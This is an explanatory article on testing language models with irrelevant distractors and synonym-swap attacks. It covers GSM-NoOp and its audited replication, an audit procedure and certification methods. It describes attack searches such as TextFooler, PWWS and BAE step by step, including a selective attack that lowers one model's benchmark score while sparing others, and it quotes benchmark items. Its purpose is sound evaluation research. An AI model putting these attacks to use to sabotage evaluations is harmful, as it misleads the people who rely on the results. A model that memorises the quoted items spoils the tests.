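
Changing "3 times" to "5 times" would fix the story. The father would have been 20 then, making him 40 now and 22 when Claire was born. Replacing Jessica's age with Claire's in the distractor would make the story impossible, since Claire's age twenty years ago would be −2. The original GSM-IC version passed Shi and colleagues' manual check, but checking only the answer will not reveal an odd story.

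Inserted sentences about the main characters need more care than those about bystanders. *DAGGER* (2026) adds distractors to mathematics problems in Bangla, including "null-effect" events that involve the main characters but have no net effect on the answer. Suppose a girl lends a friend five marbles. Her total is unchanged only if she gets them back before the time the question is about.

### Apple's GSM-NoOp

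Equations cannot show whether a reader will think an added sentence was meant to affect the answer. This is the main dispute over GSM-NoOp, a test that Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues developed largely at Apple and presented in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They started with their templates, which vary the names and numbers in 100 GSM8K questions, and added statements that seem relevant but do not affect the answer. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* reports that this produced 50 sets of 100 questions.

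In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The question is how many kiwis he has. The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

The researchers tested 25 models, and every one did worse with the added statements. These are some of their 2024 results:

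| Model | GSM8K | Names and numbers changed | GSM-NoOp | Points lost to the added statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 83.7% | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 |
| Gemma2-27B | 89.7% | 88.3% | 30.0% | 58.3 |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 76.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.2% | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 |
| o1-mini | 95.1% | 94.5% | 66.0% | 28.5 |
| o1-preview | 94.9% | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 65%, is Phi-3-mini's fall in percentage points from 83.7% on ordinary GSM8K to 18.0% on GSM-NoOp. The last column of the table is a slightly fairer measure, because GSM-NoOp questions also have new names and numbers, but the difference is small. Later criticism of the paper's statistics doesn't remove these drops, because Długosz and colleagues left the added statements out of their re-examination of GSM-Symbolic.

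Mirzadeh and colleagues then tried to help the models with better examples. Their standard prompt began with eight GSM8K problems solved step by step. In one experiment, they replaced these with eight versions of the question the model was about to receive, with different values and without the added statement. Scores for models such as Phi-3 and Llama-3-8B stayed within a standard deviation of the earlier result, although some models that were weaker on GSM8K improved considerably. In another, they used eight other GSM-NoOp questions whose solutions ignored the added statement. Llama-3-8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

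The researchers inferred from these results that the models match patterns instead of reasoning formally. In their view, a model subtracts because it has seen many problems in which a remark like the one about small kiwis calls for subtraction. They also noticed that models treated a "discount" as multiplication whatever the context. They suggested that most problems in the training data contain only necessary information, which would give a model little practice at ignoring what it doesn't need.

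The scores show that the models failed to give the expected answer. Concluding that they were pattern matching also requires the expected answer to be the only reasonable one. The paper describes manual and automated checks on the number templates, including a review of ten samples from each template, but it does not describe asking readers whether the added statements seemed irrelevant.

### A replication with an audit

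A 2026 replication tested this directly, and Benjamin Sturgeon published its audited dataset on Hugging Face. Apple had released the name-and-number variants but not GSM-NoOp, so the replicators needed new distractors. They took 1,000 of the released questions, ten from each template, and had Claude Opus 4.6 add one irrelevant but plausible numerical statement to each, using Apple's published examples as a guide. This gave 945 usable variants.

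They then had GPT-5.5 label each distractor as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 (12.4%) to be truly irrelevant, even though Opus had been instructed to avoid ambiguity.

| Kept as truly irrelevant | Rejected as ambiguous |
|---|---|
| A shop offers 15% off to anyone who buys at least 50 anchors, more than the question involves | A review finds that three of Qasim's baskets were worth two points each instead of three |
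| Luis took three unpaid days off in February, but the question is about a later month | The items were on sale for €12 each last month |
| Four of the boys are siblings of some of the girls | The same bags held 8 kg each last season |

The replicators tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, using Apple's style of prompt. On the unaudited questions, they found almost the same drop as in the original paper. On the audited ones, scores fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero. The replicators concluded that the models had reasonably treated the extra information as possibly relevant.

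This is strong evidence that much of the drop on the new questions came from distractors that may have been relevant. If GPT-4o lost about 32 points overall, as it did in Apple's test, and almost nothing on the 117 audited questions, nearly all of its extra errors were on questions that GPT-5.5 had rejected. Some of those rejections are plainly right. For example, the review of Qasim's baskets would lower his score by three points, so a model that subtracts three is correct and the answer key is wrong.

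It is less certain what the replication implies about Apple's own questions, because similar drops could come from different mixtures of bad questions and real mistakes. Korde and Resnik, in *On the Dangers of Naïve Replication*, give an example of why access to the original data matters. While replicating a study of indirect answers, they looked at the labels. In one item, someone who is asked whether they have found another school for the children replies, "We're still shopping around." The dataset counted this as a yes. People outside Apple can inspect only the few GSM-NoOp examples in Apple's paper.

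The inserted text is more clearly irrelevant in some of those examples than in others. One asks how much Liam should pay now for school supplies at stated prices, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The correct total is $291. o1-preview took 10% off every price and answered $261.90, which is last year's total and is wrong on any reasonable reading. Another example asks how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The expected answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini both left out the donated items and answered $39. Giving bread away doesn't change what it cost, but the word "if" makes the donation look like a condition of the calculation.

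The inflation example also suggests that GPT-5.5 may have been too strict. It rejected last month's sale price and last season's bag size, although both are clearly marked as out of date, like last year's prices in Liam's problem. Yet it kept Luis's unpaid days in February, which a reader can dismiss for the same reason. A filter like this can remove some of the hardest valid distractors along with the faulty ones, so the score recovers partly because the test has become easier. Using a language model as the auditor increases this risk, since it may label a distractor ambiguous because it confuses models.

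Opus also audited the distractors and kept 36%, about three times as many. The replicators measured the agreement between the two auditors with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the auditors agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The auditors' kappa was 0.32, which is poor.

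Part of the reason is that one auditor was much stricter. Auditors who keep 12% and 36% of the items must disagree on at least 24% of them, so kappa for the decision to keep or reject could have been at most about 0.4. If 0.32 refers to that decision, Opus must have kept roughly 100 of the 117 items that GPT-5.5 kept. The auditors would then have agreed fairly well about which distractors were safest but disagreed about how safe a distractor had to be to keep it.

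The drop was also indistinguishable from zero on the larger set that Opus kept, so the result does not depend on GPT-5.5's strictness. The kept distractors included at least one hard one, the anchor discount, which is the kind of statement that Mirzadeh and colleagues say models turn into a multiplication. Still, 117 questions are too few to rule out a small effect, because at an accuracy near 95%, sampling error alone is about four points in either direction.

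### Would a reasonable reader subtract the small kiwis?

The replicators base their explanation on the work of the philosopher H. P. Grice, who argued in 1975 that people in a conversation assume they are cooperating. He set out maxims that cooperative speakers follow. One is to be relevant, and *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) summarises another as giving neither too little information nor too much. When a remark seems to break a maxim, listeners look for a meaning that would be consistent with that maxim. In Korde and Resnik's example, someone answers a dinner invitation with "I have an exam tomorrow", and the listener understands this as a no.

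*The grice that damned LLMs* (2024), a blog post from the week after Apple's paper appeared, applied this to the kiwis. If a friend asked the question in a pub, the listener would assume that the size of the five kiwis mattered, perhaps because a kiwi has to reach a certain size to count. The word "but" encourages this assumption because it normally introduces something that qualifies what came before. A separate sentence such as "Five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average" would give a weaker hint.

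The blogger then told ChatGPT that the question came from an intelligence test and that such tests can include irrelevant information meant to mislead. ChatGPT answered 190. The blogger doesn't report an answer without the hint, so this is only an illustration.

One can reply that the kiwis' size is irrelevant, because the problem asks how many Oliver has, and nothing in it suggests that he threw any away or that small ones do not count. A solver may well wonder why anyone mentioned their size, but should still notice that it does not change the number. Grice's principle leaves room for this reply. As quoted in *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (2023), speakers should contribute what is required "by the accepted purpose or direction of the talk exchange". Part of the purpose of a mathematics test is to find out whether someone can pick the right numbers, and people who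 have sat a few such tests know this.

The models' working also supports the reply. o1-mini wrote, without giving a reason, that the small kiwis had to be subtracted. A cooperative listener who thought that small kiwis might not count could have said so, or given both totals. The experiment with GSM-NoOp examples is even harder to explain as cooperation, because eight solved problems had just shown the model that it should ignore such statements. But the researchers report that result for only two small models from 2024. Their other experiment, with eight versions of the same question, is less useful here because the added statement was the only new element in the final version, which may have made it look more important.

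The two explanations could describe the same learned habit. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models rarely see word problems with unnecessary information, and the replicators suggested that models expect information in a problem to be necessary. The two groups disagree about whether following this habit here is a failure of reasoning or a sensible guess about what the questioner meant.

Children sometimes use irrelevant numbers too. *Word problems*, a review of why such problems are difficult, reports that extra information lowers students' accuracy because they believe they should use every number. But *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems* found that pupils in grades 3 to 6 did no worse on problems with irrelevant numbers than on standard ones. The Star's *These Apple researchers just showed that AI bots can’t think* (2024) told readers who had answered 190 that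 they had done as well as the average grade-school child. Apple's researchers had not given the problem to any children, though, so nobody knows how many people would answer 185.

### Distractors that passed a human check

The drop in accuracy sometimes remains after an audit. *EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) added one sentence to each of 1,273 medical exam questions with four answer options. The sentence either attributes a medical detail to someone other than the patient or uses a medical term in a joke or metaphor. For example, adding "The patient's aunt mentioned that her parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers" led Llama-3.1-8B to choose teardrop cells instead of the correct answer, smudge cells.

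Two doctoral students in geriatric epidemiology independently reviewed 100 of the variants, judging whether the added sentence changed the correct option and whether a clinician would use it as evidence. Both answered no to both questions for every variant. When reviewers find no faults in a random sample of 100, the true fault rate is unlikely to be above about 3%. Yet all nine open models tested lost 19 to 32 points on each type of distractor. With extended reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B fell from 77.5% to 57.0%.

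These losses are hard to explain as sensible guesses about what the questioner intended. Llama-3.1-8B's step-by-step answer to the parrot question labeled the parrot a red herring but then used it as a clue.

The models were fairly small, with at most 27 billion parameters, and the researchers searched for damaging sentences. For each question, they used another model to write up to eight candidates for every wrong option and kept the one that pushed that model hardest towards a wrong answer. The result therefore does not contradict the finding that Opus 4.6 could ignore audited distractors in school arithmetic. But it means a tester cannot assume that a large drop comes from faulty questions, or that it comes from faulty reasoning.

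### An audit procedure

The people who solve each variant should not be the ones who label its distractor, because someone who has been told which sentence is new will find that sentence much easier to ignore. The two reviewers in the medical study knew which sentence they were judging, so their judgment supports the answer key but does not show how someone reading the question for the first time would understand it.

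1. **Check the equations.** Confirm that the new sentence leaves the answer unchanged, contradicts nothing and gives any new quantity a plausible value. If a language model writes the distractors, keep the writing and the checking separate, as *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems* (2025) does by using different prompts for each.

2. **Have people solve the variants blind.** Give each variant to several people who have not seen the seed question and do not know that the test is about irrelevant text. Give the seed question to a comparable group, to find out how often people get it wrong anyway. Ask everyone to show their working and mention anything unclear. A wrong answer alone does not prove that a variant is ambiguous, because people get distracted too. Afterwards, show the solvers the answer key and ask whether they accept it. Someone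 who sees at once that small kiwis count was probably distracted. Someone who argues that the questioner meant to exclude them has read the question differently.

3. **Label every distractor.** At least two people who did not take part in the solving should label each distractor, with the new sentence marked. They should not see any model's answers, or they may start to excuse the mistakes that models make.

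| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | No reasonable reading changes the answer | Some of the boys and girls are siblings |
| Ambiguous | The answer key is defensible, but so is another answer | The cost comparison "if we plan to donate" some of the bread |
| Relevant | The answer key is wrong | The review that lowers the value of Qasim's baskets |

If a distractor fails the audit, the tester can rewrite it and audit it again. In *Evaluating VQA in Vision Language Models using Cooperative Principles* (2026), when most of the human judges found a modified question incorrect, the researchers replaced it with a version written by one of those judges.

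4. **Report how well the labellers agreed.** Give the full count for each pair of labels, because a single statistic can mislead. In the medical study, the reviewers agreed on 97 of 100 variants when deciding whether a clinician would use the distractor as evidence. Kappa would have been only about 0.39, since almost every answer was no and the expected agreement by chance was already 95%. Hong and colleagues instead reported Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by such lopsided answers, and it came to 0.97. If one labeller is much stricter than another, as GPT-5.5 was, the counts will show that too.

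5. **Report scores before and after filtering.** Give the score on all variants, then separately for those labelled irrelevant, ambiguous and relevant, with the number of questions in each group. Compare each group with the seed questions it came from, because filtering may leave an easier or harder set of problems. Then repeat the calculation with a stricter and a looser rule, such as keeping a distractor only if every labeller calls it irrelevant, or if most of them do. If the drop disappears under both rules, faulty variants are the likely cause. If it disappears only under the stricter one, the tester should read the variants that the two rules treat differently and see whether the blind solvers got them right.

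## Building a test by swapping words for near-synonyms

Swapping one word for a near-synonym is a small change that usually doesn't alter a model's answer. Several swaps together may have a larger effect, but there are too many combinations to try them all. If each word in a ten-word sentence has five alternatives, there are six options per word, counting the original, and 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, versions of the sentence. A model that answers 100 questions a second would take about a week to test on them all. Researchers have therefore built most of these tests as attacks, in which a program searches for a combination that makes the model fail, without trying every one.

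### The search, step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that illustrates the standard procedure. TextFooler requires the model's confidence in each possible answer, but not access to the model's internals.

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the model's confidence in the correct answer falls. Rank the words by the size of the fall, leaving out function words such as "the".
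2. For the highest-ranked word, list up to 50 candidate replacements.
3. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech, and any that change the sentence too much according to a separate program that scores similarity of meaning.
4. Try each remaining candidate. If any of them flips the answer, use the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stop.
5. If none does, keep the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most and move on to the next word. Give up when the words run out.

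The importance score in the first step is I(*w*) = F(*x*) − F(*x* without *w*), where F is the model's confidence in the correct answer. If deleting the word changes the model's answer, the score also includes the rise in the model's confidence in the new answer.

Jin and colleagues attacked a film review that reads, "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." Their attack replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". The model, a small LSTM (a type of neural network), then classified the review as positive. The table uses invented confidence figures to show how the search could reach this result, starting from a confidence of 0.94 that the review is negative.

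| Word | Confidence after deleting it | Importance | Confidence after swapping in each candidate | Swap kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contrived | 0.72 | 0.22 | artificial 0.88, engineered 0.77 | engineered |
| situations | 0.80 | 0.14 | conditions 0.70, circumstances 0.61 | circumstances |
| totally | 0.83 | 0.11 | completely 0.56, fully 0.45 | fully |

Each deletion is made to the original review, whereas each swap is added to the earlier ones. After the third swap, the model's confidence in "negative" is below one half, so it answers "positive" and the search stops. A real run would also rank words such as "estranged", and would leave a word unchanged if no candidate passed the filters or lowered the confidence.

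For the ten-word sentence with five alternatives per word, this search needs at most 61 answers from the model: one for the original, ten for the deletions and fifty for the swaps. But it never changes an earlier swap, so it can miss a combination that works.

Much of the effect of swapping words comes from choosing which ones to replace. Jin and colleagues used their program, TextFooler, to attack BERT, a 2018 language model that they had trained further to classify short film reviews. TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. When it replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

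Many commercial models return an answer without a confidence score. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) describes a search that works without one. It picks 30% of the word positions at random and puts in random synonyms until the answer becomes wrong. It then restores original words for as long as the answer stays wrong, starting with those that bring the text closest to the original. A tester could also estimate confidence by asking the same question several times and counting the correct answers, as Huang and colleagues did in their search for distractors.

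### Where the replacements come from

Candidate replacements can come from a dictionary. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) took them from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. Their attack, PWWS, also replaces names with other names of the same type, such as one place with another, which can change the facts in the text.

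PWWS orders the words differently from TextFooler. A word can matter a great deal to the model and still have no synonym that does any harm, so the attack gives each word a score that combines both considerations:

H(*w*) = softmax(S(*w*)) × ΔP(*w*)

S(*w*) is the fall in confidence when an "unknown word" marker replaces the word, and ΔP(*w*) is the fall caused by its most damaging synonym. Softmax turns the S values into positive weights that add up to 1. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, ordering words by S alone changed 14.4% of the words and reduced one network's accuracy to 9.6%, while PWWS changed 3.8% of the words and reduced it to 5.5%. In one review, changing "funny" to "laughable" flipped the verdict from positive with 97% confidence to negative with 75%, although "laughable" is often an insult.

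TextFooler finds candidate replacements for a word among its neighbours in a word-embedding space, where a list of numbers represents each word and words with similar uses lie close together. Antonyms often have similar uses too, so the attack uses a version of the space that other researchers had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

The earlier genetic attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) uses neighbours from the same kind of space but searches differently. It begins with 60 copies of the text, each with one swap. In every round it picks pairs of copies, favouring those that bring the model closest to the wrong answer, and builds a new copy from each pair by taking each word at random from either one. It then makes one more swap in the new copy. The attack runs for up to 20 rounds and may change at most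 20% of the words in a review.

Keeping many copies lets the genetic attack recover from a bad early choice. It succeeded on 97% of the film reviews that an LSTM had classified correctly, while the same swapping routine without a population succeeded on 52%. Both versions pick words at random, favouring those with many neighbours, rather than ranking them by deletion. TextFooler's results suggest that such ranking can make up for a much simpler search.

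A language model such as BERT, which was trained to predict hidden words, can also suggest candidates that fit a particular sentence. In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) hid each word to measure its importance, but left the words visible when using BERT to generate replacements. If "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" fits just as well, but leaving "cat" visible steers BERT towards words with a similar meaning. BERT still doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so for reviews the researchers used a dictionary to remove known antonyms. Another BERT-based attack, BAE, can insert words as well as replace them, according to *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), so a tester who wants only substitutions has to turn the insertions off.

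These are the original results on IMDB reviews, with some success rates worked out from the accuracies before and after the attack:

| Attack | Source of candidates | Model attacked | Attack success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack (2018) | Embedding neighbours | LSTM | 97% | 14.7% |
| PWWS (2019) | WordNet | Two-directional LSTM | 98% | 3.4% |
| TextFooler (2019) | Embedding neighbours | LSTM | 99.7% | 5.1% |
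| TextFooler (2019) | Embedding neighbours | BERT | 85% | 6.1% |
| BERT-Attack (2020) | BERT's predictions | BERT | 87% | 4.4% |
| Genetic attack, repeated in 2020 | Embedding neighbours | BERT | about 50% | 4.9% |

All of these models are long out of date, and each was trained for a single classification task. The attacks' success rates depend heavily on that task. PWWS succeeded on only about 37% of news articles that two networks had to sort into four topics, and the genetic attack succeeded on 70% of sentence pairs where the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from the other.

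The last three rows are the most comparable because those attacks targeted the same kind of model, although the genetic attack ran on only 50 reviews. BERT-Attack queried the model 454 times per review, TextFooler 1,134 times and the genetic attack 6,493 times. In a separate timing test, the genetic attack took about 43 minutes per review and BERT-Attack took 16 seconds.

The attacks in the table also differ in their searches and filters, so the table doesn't show which source of candidates is best. *TextAttack* (2020) describes a software toolkit that allows a fairer comparison. The toolkit represents each attack as a goal, a source of candidates, a set of constraints and a search method, so a tester can change only the source of candidates.

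### Proving that no listed swap works

If the tester fixes the list of allowed replacements, it is sometimes possible to prove that no combination of them changes the answer. Such a proof is a certificate. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, define the list S(*w*) for each word as its nearest neighbours in an embedding space, up to eight of them within a set distance. A certificate for a text *x* with the correct label *y* states:

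f(*x*′) = f(*x*) = *y* for every *x*′ in which each word is either the original *w* or a member of S(*w*)

A 100-word review with five alternatives per word has about 10⁷⁸ versions, too many to check one by one. Certification methods instead calculate how far the model's output could move with the most damaging listed option in every position. Suppose a model gives "negative" a score of 4.0 and "positive" a score of 1.0, and the calculation shows that no combination of swaps can move either score by more than 1.2. "Negative" then stays at 2.8 or above and "positive" at 2.2 or below, so the answer can't change.

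Bouri and Saoud get their bound from a matrix M, whose entries limit how sensitive each output is to each input. If the inputs move by amounts δ, output *i* can move by at most the sum of M*ᵢⱼ*|δ*ⱼ*| over all inputs *j*. They train the model both to classify correctly and to keep these entries small. An LSTM trained this way correctly classified 89.6% of unaltered IMDB reviews, 76.8% under PWWS and 77.8% under the genetic attack. Without this training, the scores were 89.1%, 0.2% and 1.6%.

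This is a large improvement, but the paper also claims 84.3% "certified robust accuracy", which is the model's accuracy under a third attack. A certificate has to hold against every attack that uses the list. The genetic attack uses the same kind of list and lowered accuracy to 77.8%, so the certified figure can't be higher than that.

Calculating such bounds for a large language model is very difficult, and impossible without access to its inner workings. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, use voting instead. Their method makes 1,000 altered copies of an input, each of which keeps some randomly chosen original words and has synonyms in place of the rest. It discards copies whose meaning seems to have drifted and takes the model's most common answer on the others. Changing *d* of the *n* words can affect only the copies that keep at least one of those words. If each copy keeps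 *s* words, their share is at most:

Δ = 1 − C(*n* − *d*, *s*) / C(*n*, *s*)

C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* words from *n*. For a 20-word review whose copies each keep two original words, changing one word affects 10% of the copies, changing three affects 28%, and changing four affects 37%. If at least 85% of the copies produce the answer "positive", a majority will still do so after any three words are changed, but changing four could remove that majority, so the certificate covers three words.

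With OpenAI's GPT-3.5, now a very old model, the certificates covered an average of 1.58 changed words on short film reviews, 3.51 on news articles and 1.16 on GSM8K problems. They hold with 95% confidence and apply only to the vote, not to a single answer from GPT-3.5. The method first has a language model cut the input down to its most important words, and the certificate covers only the shortened text.

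Another weakness in the argument is the assumption that changing a word makes no difference to the copies that drop it. But CluCERT fills each gap with a synonym of the dropped word, so changing a word can still affect what replaces it.

Even a sound certificate is only as useful as the list of substitute words it covers. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, took words that TextFooler had replaced in news articles and listed the 30 nearest neighbours of each. According to WordNet, an average of only 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the sense used in the article, and another 1.01 were synonyms in some other sense. WordNet misses some reasonable replacements, but a tester would clearly not choose most of the words on such a list.

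If the synonym list has bad entries, a model can earn a certificate for the wrong behaviour. Jin and colleagues give the example of a model that reads "a kid with red hat is running" and has to decide whether "a kid is running" follows, which it does. If the list allows "girl" for "kid", the second sentence becomes "a girl is running", which no longer follows, so a careful reader would change the answer. A model with a certificate for this list is guaranteed to get the new version wrong. The certificate also doesn't cover good synonyms that the list leaves out. If a model fails to earn a certificate, the cause may be a swap that should have changed its answer.

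Free-form insertion has no natural list of candidates comparable to a word's synonyms. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-word sequences, and there is no original word to narrow the choice. A tester can write a finite list of distractors, like the 58,052 variants in GSM-IC, and try every one, but the result covers only those sentences.

### Turning attack outputs into a fixed test set

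Running a new search against every model takes a lot of computation, so a tester can instead run the attack once, save the successful variants with their answer keys, audit them, and give the same set to every later model. AdvGLUE is an English test set of this type, based on a collection of language tasks called GLUE. Researchers later extended it to large language models in a project called DecodingTrust (Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn, 2025, *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*).

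The saved variants are the ones that the attacked model got wrong, so that model scores zero on them. Other models may have quite different weaknesses. Jin and colleagues took altered IMDB reviews that had fooled a small convolutional network and gave them to BERT, which got 90.2% right, almost the same as its 90.9% on unaltered reviews. When they attacked BERT directly, it got 13.6% right, so a tester with only the fixed set would have wrongly concluded that word swaps hardly affect it.

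Failures carry over from one model to another more often in some tasks than in others. On altered sentence pairs that had fooled another network, BERT scored 67.7%, compared with 89.4% on the original pairs and 4.0% on pairs altered to fool BERT itself. Li and colleagues found that similar models share more of their failures, at least on a test of this sort. When they altered text to fool either the smaller or the larger of two versions of BERT and tested the other version on it, accuracy was about 45%.

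A high score on a fixed set may therefore mean only that the model differs from the one the attacker used. Building the set from attacks on several dissimilar models reduces this problem, and reporting scores separately for each attacked model makes it visible. Keeping only the variants that all of these models get wrong would make the set harder, but it would then measure only the weaknesses they share.

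### Results on large language models

Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained a small Polish model on each of five classification tasks and used it to find the words that mattered most, which avoided searching against large models. They then altered up to ten of those words in each text and tested three larger models on the altered texts. Some alterations were typing errors, and others replaced a word with a related one from Słowosieć, the Polish counterpart of WordNet. The table gives the attack success rates for two tasks, averaged over the number of words changed.

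| Task | Model | Accuracy on original texts | Related words | Keyboard typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting cyberbullying | Llama-3.1-8B | 87% | 6.2% | 14.8% |
| | Mistral-7B | 82% | 5.6% | 34.8% |
| | Bielik-7B | 65% | 17.3% | 45.2% |
| Rating hotel and medical reviews | Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 1.3% | 5.1% |
| | Mistral-7B | 68% | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| | Bielik-7B | 40% | 24.2% | 30.2% |

Swapping in related words hurt every model less than keyboard typos did on all five tasks. Part of the gap may come from the method, because a program can misspell any word but can't always find a related one. Słowosieć also links words that aren't synonyms, such as a general term and a more specific one, so some of these swaps change the meaning.

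Bielik had the highest rates for related words, but it was also the weakest model on the original texts in these two tasks. A model that gets only 40% right is probably close to guessing on many reviews, and its answers may flip for almost any reason. The rates for Llama and Mistral are more informative, and are far below the success rates of the attacks on LSTMs and BERT. That doesn't prove that newer models resist swaps better, because the Polish test didn't include a search for the most damaging replacement for each model.

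Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) ran such a search in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*. They used 285 questions from MMLU, the general-knowledge test, and three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. The attack, BAE, could change the instruction and the question but not the four answer options. The researchers guided it using the probability that the attacked model assigned to each answer letter.

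| Model attacked | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 69% | 59% |
| Qwen2-7B | 52% | 60% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 53% | 53% |
| Mistral-7B | 68% | 64% | 47% |

BAE succeeded on 20% to 30% of the questions that the attacked model had first answered correctly. The attacked model lost 12 to 22 points, while the other two lost 5 to 9 on the same variants. Some of the damage therefore carried over, but much of it was specific to the attacked model. The attack on Qwen2, for example, turned its five-point lead over Llama into an eight-point deficit.

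The researchers then tried to lower one model's accuracy without lowering the others', using a rule that accepted a variant only if the target model got it wrong and the other two got it right. When Mistral was the target, its accuracy fell from 59% to 46%, while Qwen2 stayed at 74% and Llama rose from 69% to 71%. The rule may also remove some faulty questions, because two models must still choose the expected answer, but they could have memorised it from such a widely used test. Some of the swaps were odd. The researchers report that "altitude" appeared in technical questions where it doesn't belong, and that "Answer:" became "note".

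Dubrovsky and colleagues also suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to some of these changes, because the largest Llama model they tested lost more points than the smaller ones. But in that comparison, the largest model was always the target of the attack. The 11-billion-parameter and 3-billion-parameter models each lost 17 points when they were the target.

An attacker can do something similar without seeing the target's probabilities. In another experiment, the researchers trained a separate model to paraphrase questions so that Qwen2.5-7B would get them wrong but the other models would answer as before. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 81% to 71%, and the other models' accuracy fell by less. Anyone who publishes a fixed set of altered questions should therefore name the models used to create it and explain how other models' answers affected the selection. Otherwise, readers can't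 tell whether a model scored low because it is weak or because the test was designed to make it fail.

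## Checking that a swapped word leaves the answer unchanged

An attack counts as successful whenever the model's answer changes, even if the correct answer changed too. Suppose a program edits the Jessica problem by replacing "years" with "days", a reasonable substitute in a phrase like "in his final years". The second sentence becomes "In two days, Claire will be 20 years old", so Claire is presumably 19 now and Jessica is 25. A model that answers 25 is correct, but a tester still using the original answer of 24 will record a failure. The high success rates of word-swapping attacks are therefore unreliable until someone has checked that the swaps leave the correct answer unchanged.

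### Four constraints

Morris and colleagues illustrated their four kinds of constraint on an attack by altering Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" to violate each one.

| Constraint | Requirement | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The variant means the same as the original | "a winter's day" |
| Grammar | The change adds no grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee" |
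| Overlap | Most of the characters stay the same | "5umm3r's day" and similar garbling throughout |
| Non-suspicion | A reader would not suspect tampering | "Am I gonna compare thee" |

The constraints that matter depend on the purpose of the attack. A student trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, while people who read a pirated document know that someone has altered it and don't mind. In a robustness test, a sentence can look a little odd as long as the answer stays the same. None of the four constraints guarantees an unchanged answer, but preserving meaning comes closest, because texts with the same meaning usually have the same answer.

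A swap that preserves the meaning can still change the answer. If the task is to say whether a passage is in modern or Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" does this. In other cases, the meaning of a word changes but the correct answer stays the same. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) includes a review that called a film one of the "dullest" the reviewer had ever seen. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", and the model's classification changed to positive. Human readers still gave the altered review 1.0 out of 5 for sentiment, the lowest possible score, presumably because the rest of the review was clearly negative.

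If people check whether a swapped word preserves the meaning of the text, they will reject some variants that a robustness test could use, because a swap can change the meaning without changing the correct answer. Much of the disagreement about how bad word-swapping attacks are comes from comparing audits that check meaning with audits that check the answer.

### Asking whether the meaning survived

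Morris and colleagues evaluated TextFooler's attacks on BERT and the genetic attack on an LSTM, using film and business reviews. They asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning of the original, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed a minimum average of 4. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. Earlier studies had often asked only how similar the two texts were. That question tends to produce high scores, because two long reviews that differ in three words are similar even if one of those words reverses the reviewer's opinion.

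The attacks did little better at meeting the other constraints. LanguageTool, a grammar checker, found more errors in the variant than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's outputs and 32% of the genetic attack's. Judges shown a mixture of real and altered film reviews classified 69.2% of them correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers then built a stricter TextFooler. It accepted a replacement only if the two words' embeddings had a similarity of at least 0.9, up from 0.5. The whole passages also had to have a similarity of at least 0.98, and LanguageTool had to find no new errors. Average ratings for preserving meaning rose to between 3.94 and 4.18 on three sets of reviews. Against BERT, the attack success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15% across five datasets.

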